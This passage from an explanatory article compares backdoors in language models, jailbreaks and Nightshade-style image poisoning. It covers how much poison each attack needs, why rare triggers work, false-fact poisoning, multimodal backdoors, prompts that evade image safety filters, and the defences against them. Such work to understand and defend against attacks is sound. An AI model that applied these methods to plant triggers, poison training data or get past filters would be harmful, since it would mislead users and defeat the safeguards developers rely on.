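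Still, any damage has likely been small. To poison a common concept, artists would probably need many thousands of altered pictures, suitably captioned and all pushing the model towards the same wrong concept. The experiments achieved this because one team prepared all the poisoned pictures. Thousands of artists who choose their own pictures, labels and settings are unlikely to be as consistent, and companies have had a published method for detecting such altered pictures since 2025.

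## What the three attacks share and where they differ

Backdoors, jailbreaks and image poisoning all exploit what a model learned, or failed to learn, from its training data, but they differ in most other ways. The table compares the typical case of each, using Nightshade as the example of image poisoning.

| | Backdoor in a language model | Jailbreak | Poisoned image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
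| Where does it enter? | Training data, or the weights directly | The prompt | Training pictures |
| Does it change the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it need a trigger? | Yes | No, but the user has to write a special prompt | No, ordinary prompts bring out the effect |
| Whom does it affect? | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | The user who writes the prompt, and anyone the answer helps to harm | Everyone who asks for the concept or a related one |
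| What does the attacker want? | A chosen behaviour at a chosen moment | An answer the model would normally refuse | Wrong pictures, often to discourage unlicensed training |
| What repairs the damage? | Further training, which sometimes fails, or retraining without the poison | Safety training that covers the tactic, or filters around the model | Going back to an earlier version, or retraining without the poison |

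A well-made backdoor almost never activates by accident. After the full training process, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never issued the planted command on a standard set of ordinary requests. Nightshade, in contrast, works only if it affects ordinary users. This makes it easier to notice, because a user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see that something is wrong.

This difference comes from the trigger, not the kind of model. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned language models without a trigger, making the models favour one product over another or repeat a false comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. Anyone who asked about the subject could get the biased answer.

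Poisoning could also protect text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could use a gibberish backdoor for this. If an owner put the trigger on a page, a poisoned model that retrieved the page would write nonsense instead of using its contents. Nightshade penalises a company for training on an artist's work, whereas this backdoor would stop an already trained model from using the page, and would work only if somebody had poisoned the model first.

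*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, sorts defences against poisoning by whether they work before, during or after training. Removing suspicious examples before training does nothing against a jailbreak, which involves no poisoned data. Repair depends partly on what the developer knows about the attack. A developer who finds a jailbreak has the prompt and can check whether a repair works, whereas one who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Nightshade's effects are visible, but Shan and colleagues argue that a company has few options beyond returning to an older version of the model, because methods for making a model forget selected data don't work well at that scale.

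### Competition with clean data

The amount of poison an attacker needs follows different rules in the two best-known results. About 250 documents gave language models a gibberish backdoor whether they trained on 12 billion or 260 billion tokens, as Souly and colleagues found. Nightshade needed altered pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. One explanation fits both: poison competes mainly with clean examples that teach the model to do something else in the same situation. As a rough formula,

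n ≈ n₀ + s · m

where n is the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs and m is the number of clean examples that contradict the planted behaviour. The constant s is the number of poisoned examples it takes to offset each of those, and n₀ is the minimum needed to teach the behaviour at all.

For a rare trigger, m stays close to zero however large the dataset becomes, so n stays close to n₀. But "dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of captioned pictures, which makes 1,000 clean pictures in a dataset of a million and 600,000 in a dataset of 600 million. With s = 0.02, the attacker therefore needs 20 more altered pictures in the smaller dataset and 12,000 more in the larger one. Counting pictures of puppies and wolves as well would raise both figures.

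Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on both kinds of attack in one experiment. The two results come from different models, data and measures of success, and the formula is only a way to compare them.

The nearest test in text is by Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*. They trained BERT, an older language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and used words of different frequencies as triggers. For each word, they looked for the smallest share of poisoned reviews that made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. This share rose almost linearly with the word's frequency. Their lower bound, with all shares in per cent, was

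poisoned share ≥ 0.15 + 0.092 · (share of reviews containing the word)

In a training set of 42,500 reviews, the reported size of this dataset, a word that never occurs in the clean reviews would need at least 64 poisoned reviews to work as a backdoor trigger. A word that occurs in a tenth of the reviews would need about 455, so every 100 clean reviews containing the word raise the number needed by about nine. If half of those clean reviews already had the label the attacker wanted, only the other half weakened the backdoor, and the increase was about 18 poisoned reviews for every 100 clean reviews that did so.

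The line's intercept corresponds to n₀ and its slope to s. But the dataset's size was fixed, so the results can't show whether the minimum in a larger dataset would be the same share (0.15%) or the same count.

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides similar evidence. With the poison rate fixed at 5%, rarer trigger words gave higher success rates, although the paper compared only four words. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) adds some theoretical support by proving that the best trigger of a given size shifts inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest.

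### A constant count in an image model

If competition explains the difference, an image model should also need the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size when the trigger is rare. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) found roughly this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. With 300 poisoned pictures, each carrying a small patch as the trigger, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%.

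They measured strength by how similar the network's representations of two different pictures became when both had the patch. This is less direct than an attack success rate, but it varies less between runs. It also let them train only eight networks per setting, instead of the 32 in their main tests.

With 75 poisoned pictures, the backdoor remained strong up to a million training pictures and weakened at two and three million. Hardly any clean pictures would have contained the patch, so competition from clean pictures that did can't explain the decline. Dilution by clean pictures in general seems to matter when there is barely enough poison for the attack to work.

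Carlini and Terzis also tried to make the network misclassify one particular picture, without a trigger. Three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, perhaps because a single picture has almost no clean examples to counteract them. But 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time, and 15 should have worked better than three if only the count mattered. The two tests used different datasets, so the comparison is loose, but it is another reason to treat the constant count as an approximation.

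### Does earlier training count?

Nightshade's 2% figure comes from a model trained from scratch. When already trained models were updated, about 100 altered pictures were enough, far fewer than 2% of the pictures of the concept in their earlier training data. The formula is therefore badly wrong if m includes everything a model was ever trained on.

The formula fits better if m counts only the clean pictures in the update, of which perhaps 100 showed a dog. But 2% of 100 is two, so the minimum, n₀, would have to account for nearly all of the 100 altered pictures. The experiments can't separate that minimum from the number of pictures, if any, needed to overcome the earlier training.

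Research on false facts also suggests that earlier training offers little protection. *Layer of Truth*, a 2025 paper, describes language models that continued pretraining on text with false statements mixed in. A higher share of false statements changed more answers from correct to false, as expected if clean and poisoned data compete. However, answers about common, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. The models had presumably seen the common facts far more often, so those should have been the hardest to change if old clean data had as much influence as new poison.

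How often a trigger appears in later clean data also doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), researchers planted several triggers in a language model and then fine-tuned it on clean text. For most triggers, appearing more often in that text didn't weaken the backdoor. The exceptions included words that express approval or disapproval, which lost much of their effect when the clean task was to judge whether a text was positive. Clean examples seem to weaken a backdoor when they teach the model what the trigger word means for the task, and much less when the word merely occurs in them.

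Clean data that resembles the poison can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues showed, and the formula leaves this out completely.

A direct test would train the same type of model on datasets of increasing size, poisoning each dataset once with a rare trigger and once through a common concept, to find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works in each case. If competition is the explanation, that number should barely change for the trigger but grow with the dataset for the concept. Zhang and colleagues had much of the necessary setup, because they tested attacks with and without triggers in the same training process. But they always used 100 billion tokens, and they lowered the poison rate only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%.

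### Rare triggers are easier to spot

A rare trigger word needs few poisoned examples because few clean examples contain it. For the same reason, it nearly always appears with the same label, which stands out in a simple plot of the training data. Li, Mekala and colleagues built a defence on this link between word frequency and poisoning. Since a working trigger needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, their program can rule out any word that looks suspicious in fewer examples than that. On three sets of reviews, it found every trigger and removed more than 95% of the poisoned examples. They designed it for single-word triggers in text classifiers, so these results don't extend to triggers that are topics or writing styles.

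An attacker needs more poison for a common concept, but that poison is harder to find by counting because there is more ordinary variation to hide it in. Shan and colleagues considered monitoring for concepts whose frequency suddenly rises. When they drew two random samples of 500,000 captioned pictures from the same collection, the frequencies of more than 19% of the concepts differed by over 30%. Adding 300 altered pictures to the dataset of the model trained from scratch raised the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%.

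### False facts as a counterpart to Nightshade

The closest text equivalent of Nightshade is a false statement that a model learns during training and repeats to everyone. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight language models, ranging from 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same text with the true capitals.

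When tested directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In a guessing game that then tested the same knowledge, the model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. Training on the false capital raised the rate at which the rule picked it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

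The attack also led to wrong answers other than the planted one. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct picks fell 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while the share of picks for the false capital rose only 10.3 points. The model sometimes treated the true capital as correct and sometimes the false one, and the fixed rule could then select a third city.

Nightshade's effect looks more uniform, since longer and more varied prompts hardly changed its success rate. But all those prompts named the poisoned concept, so they resemble the direct question more than the game. A fairer comparison would need a task where the generator has to use what it learned about dogs, but the prompt doesn't contain the word "dog".

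Further training on the true capitals corrected the model's direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales, when police had charged 24 people over fires they suspected were deliberate. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts. They often still repeated the arson story when they no longer gave the inflated number, so a developer who checks a repair by asking only for the number could miss the remaining misinformation.

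### Pixels and tokens

Nightshade can hide its poison in changes that people can't see, because a picture contains many values and each can change very slightly. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Shan and colleagues used, has 786,432 values, one for each of three colours in every pixel. The values move in steps, usually from 0 to 255, but one step is too small to notice.

Suppose a network extracts a feature that is a weighted sum of an image's 786,432 pixel values, with all the weights about the same size, w. Moving every value one step in the direction that raises the sum changes the feature by 786,432 · w. Moving one value the full 255 steps changes it by only 255 · w, about 3,000 times less. Many invisible changes can therefore affect the network far more than one visible change. Real feature extractors are more complicated, but for small changes they behave roughly like a weighted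 sum, so a program can calculate a useful direction for every pixel at once.

According to the 2023 statistical analysis of backdoors, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough for a backdoor to work if clean data occupy only a thin slice of all possible inputs. Images probably come close to meeting this condition, since random pixel values almost never look like a photograph.

Text can't be changed in steps as small as those possible in an image. An attacker can replace the token "dog" with another token but can't make it 1% more like "cat". The model turns tokens into lists of continuous numbers, but someone who only publishes text can't adjust those numbers directly. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Fendley and colleagues give the example of adding the word "no", a tiny change that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

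Attackers who poison text have to hide the pattern in wording that looks natural. They can use synonyms, an unusual sentence structure, a literary style or a topic. Each example then reads normally, and the pattern appears only when a reviewer compares many of them. The Silent Branding attack hides logos in pictures the same way. The volume of text also helps attackers, because nobody reads all of a pretraining dataset.

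The number lists of Clarke and colleagues, which could teach a model to answer in German, may be the closest thing in text to an invisible perturbation. Like a Nightshade picture, each list looked harmless to a person but moved the model's weights in a particular direction. However, this kind of transfer requires the model that writes the lists and the model that learns from them to start from the same weights. Nightshade's pictures usually worked even when the researchers prepared them with a different generator from the one being attacked.

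Defenders also have different options against the two kinds of concealment. A program such as LightShed can subtract a perturbation and keep the picture, because the perturbation isn't part of what the picture shows. A defender can't subtract a topic or a style from a text, and would have to rewrite the text or discard it.

### Models that handle both pictures and text

An attacker can backdoor a model that writes text about pictures so that the trigger is something the picture shows, rather than a strange word or an altered pixel. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a captioning model that behaves normally until a picture contains a chosen object, such as a surfboard, and then adds a planted phrase to the caption.

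This attack falls between an ordinary backdoor and Nightshade. As in a backdoor, a specific feature activates the behaviour, but that feature might appear in any user's holiday photograph. If clean and poisoned examples compete here too, a common object should require more poisoned examples than a rare one, because more clean pictures would show it with a normal caption.

*Token by Token, Compromised*, a 2026 paper, describes an attack on models that produce both text and pictures. A single trigger in the prompt makes such a model generate a picture with a planted logo or symbol, along with matching text such as praise or a harmful link. Separate sets of poisoned training pairs teach the model to connect the trigger with the picture and the picture with the text, and the model then combines the two connections. An auditor who looks for links between triggers and text in the training data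 could miss an attack that links them through a picture.

### Where jailbreaks belong

Jailbreaks and backdoors for harmful compliance both aim to make a model comply with harmful requests. A backdoor is planted in the model beforehand, while a jailbreak works through the prompt, so comparing the model with a clean one can often distinguish them. Nightshade poisons training data to damage an ability that the generator had or was about to learn, such as drawing dogs, whereas a jailbreak exposes an ability that safety training left in place.

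The attacks on image models most similar to jailbreaks are prompts that get past a generator's safety filter and produce pictures the developer meant to block. Like jailbreaks, these prompts leave the model's weights unchanged and don't affect what other users receive. But a chat model learns to refuse through training, while many image services rely on separate filters that check the prompt or the finished picture. Getting past such a filter is more like evading the classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs than like overcoming the model's own refusal.

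Some jailbreaks, like backdoors and data poisoning, exploit gaps in the training data. Wei and colleagues argued that some jailbreaks work because safety training included few or no requests in a similar form. A rare backdoor trigger works where clean data are scarce, and Nightshade works best on concepts with few pictures. Unlike a poisoner, who fills the gap with their own examples, a jailbreaker finds one that the developer left open.

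The parallel doesn't cover every jailbreak, because some exploit a conflict between helpfulness and safety, which can arise even for requests that safety training covers well. Where the parallel holds, it suggests that extra data will help most when the developer knows where the gap is. A known jailbreak tactic shows the developer what kind of example to add, and a generator that draws cats for "dog" shows which pictures to check, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger gives the developer no such information.
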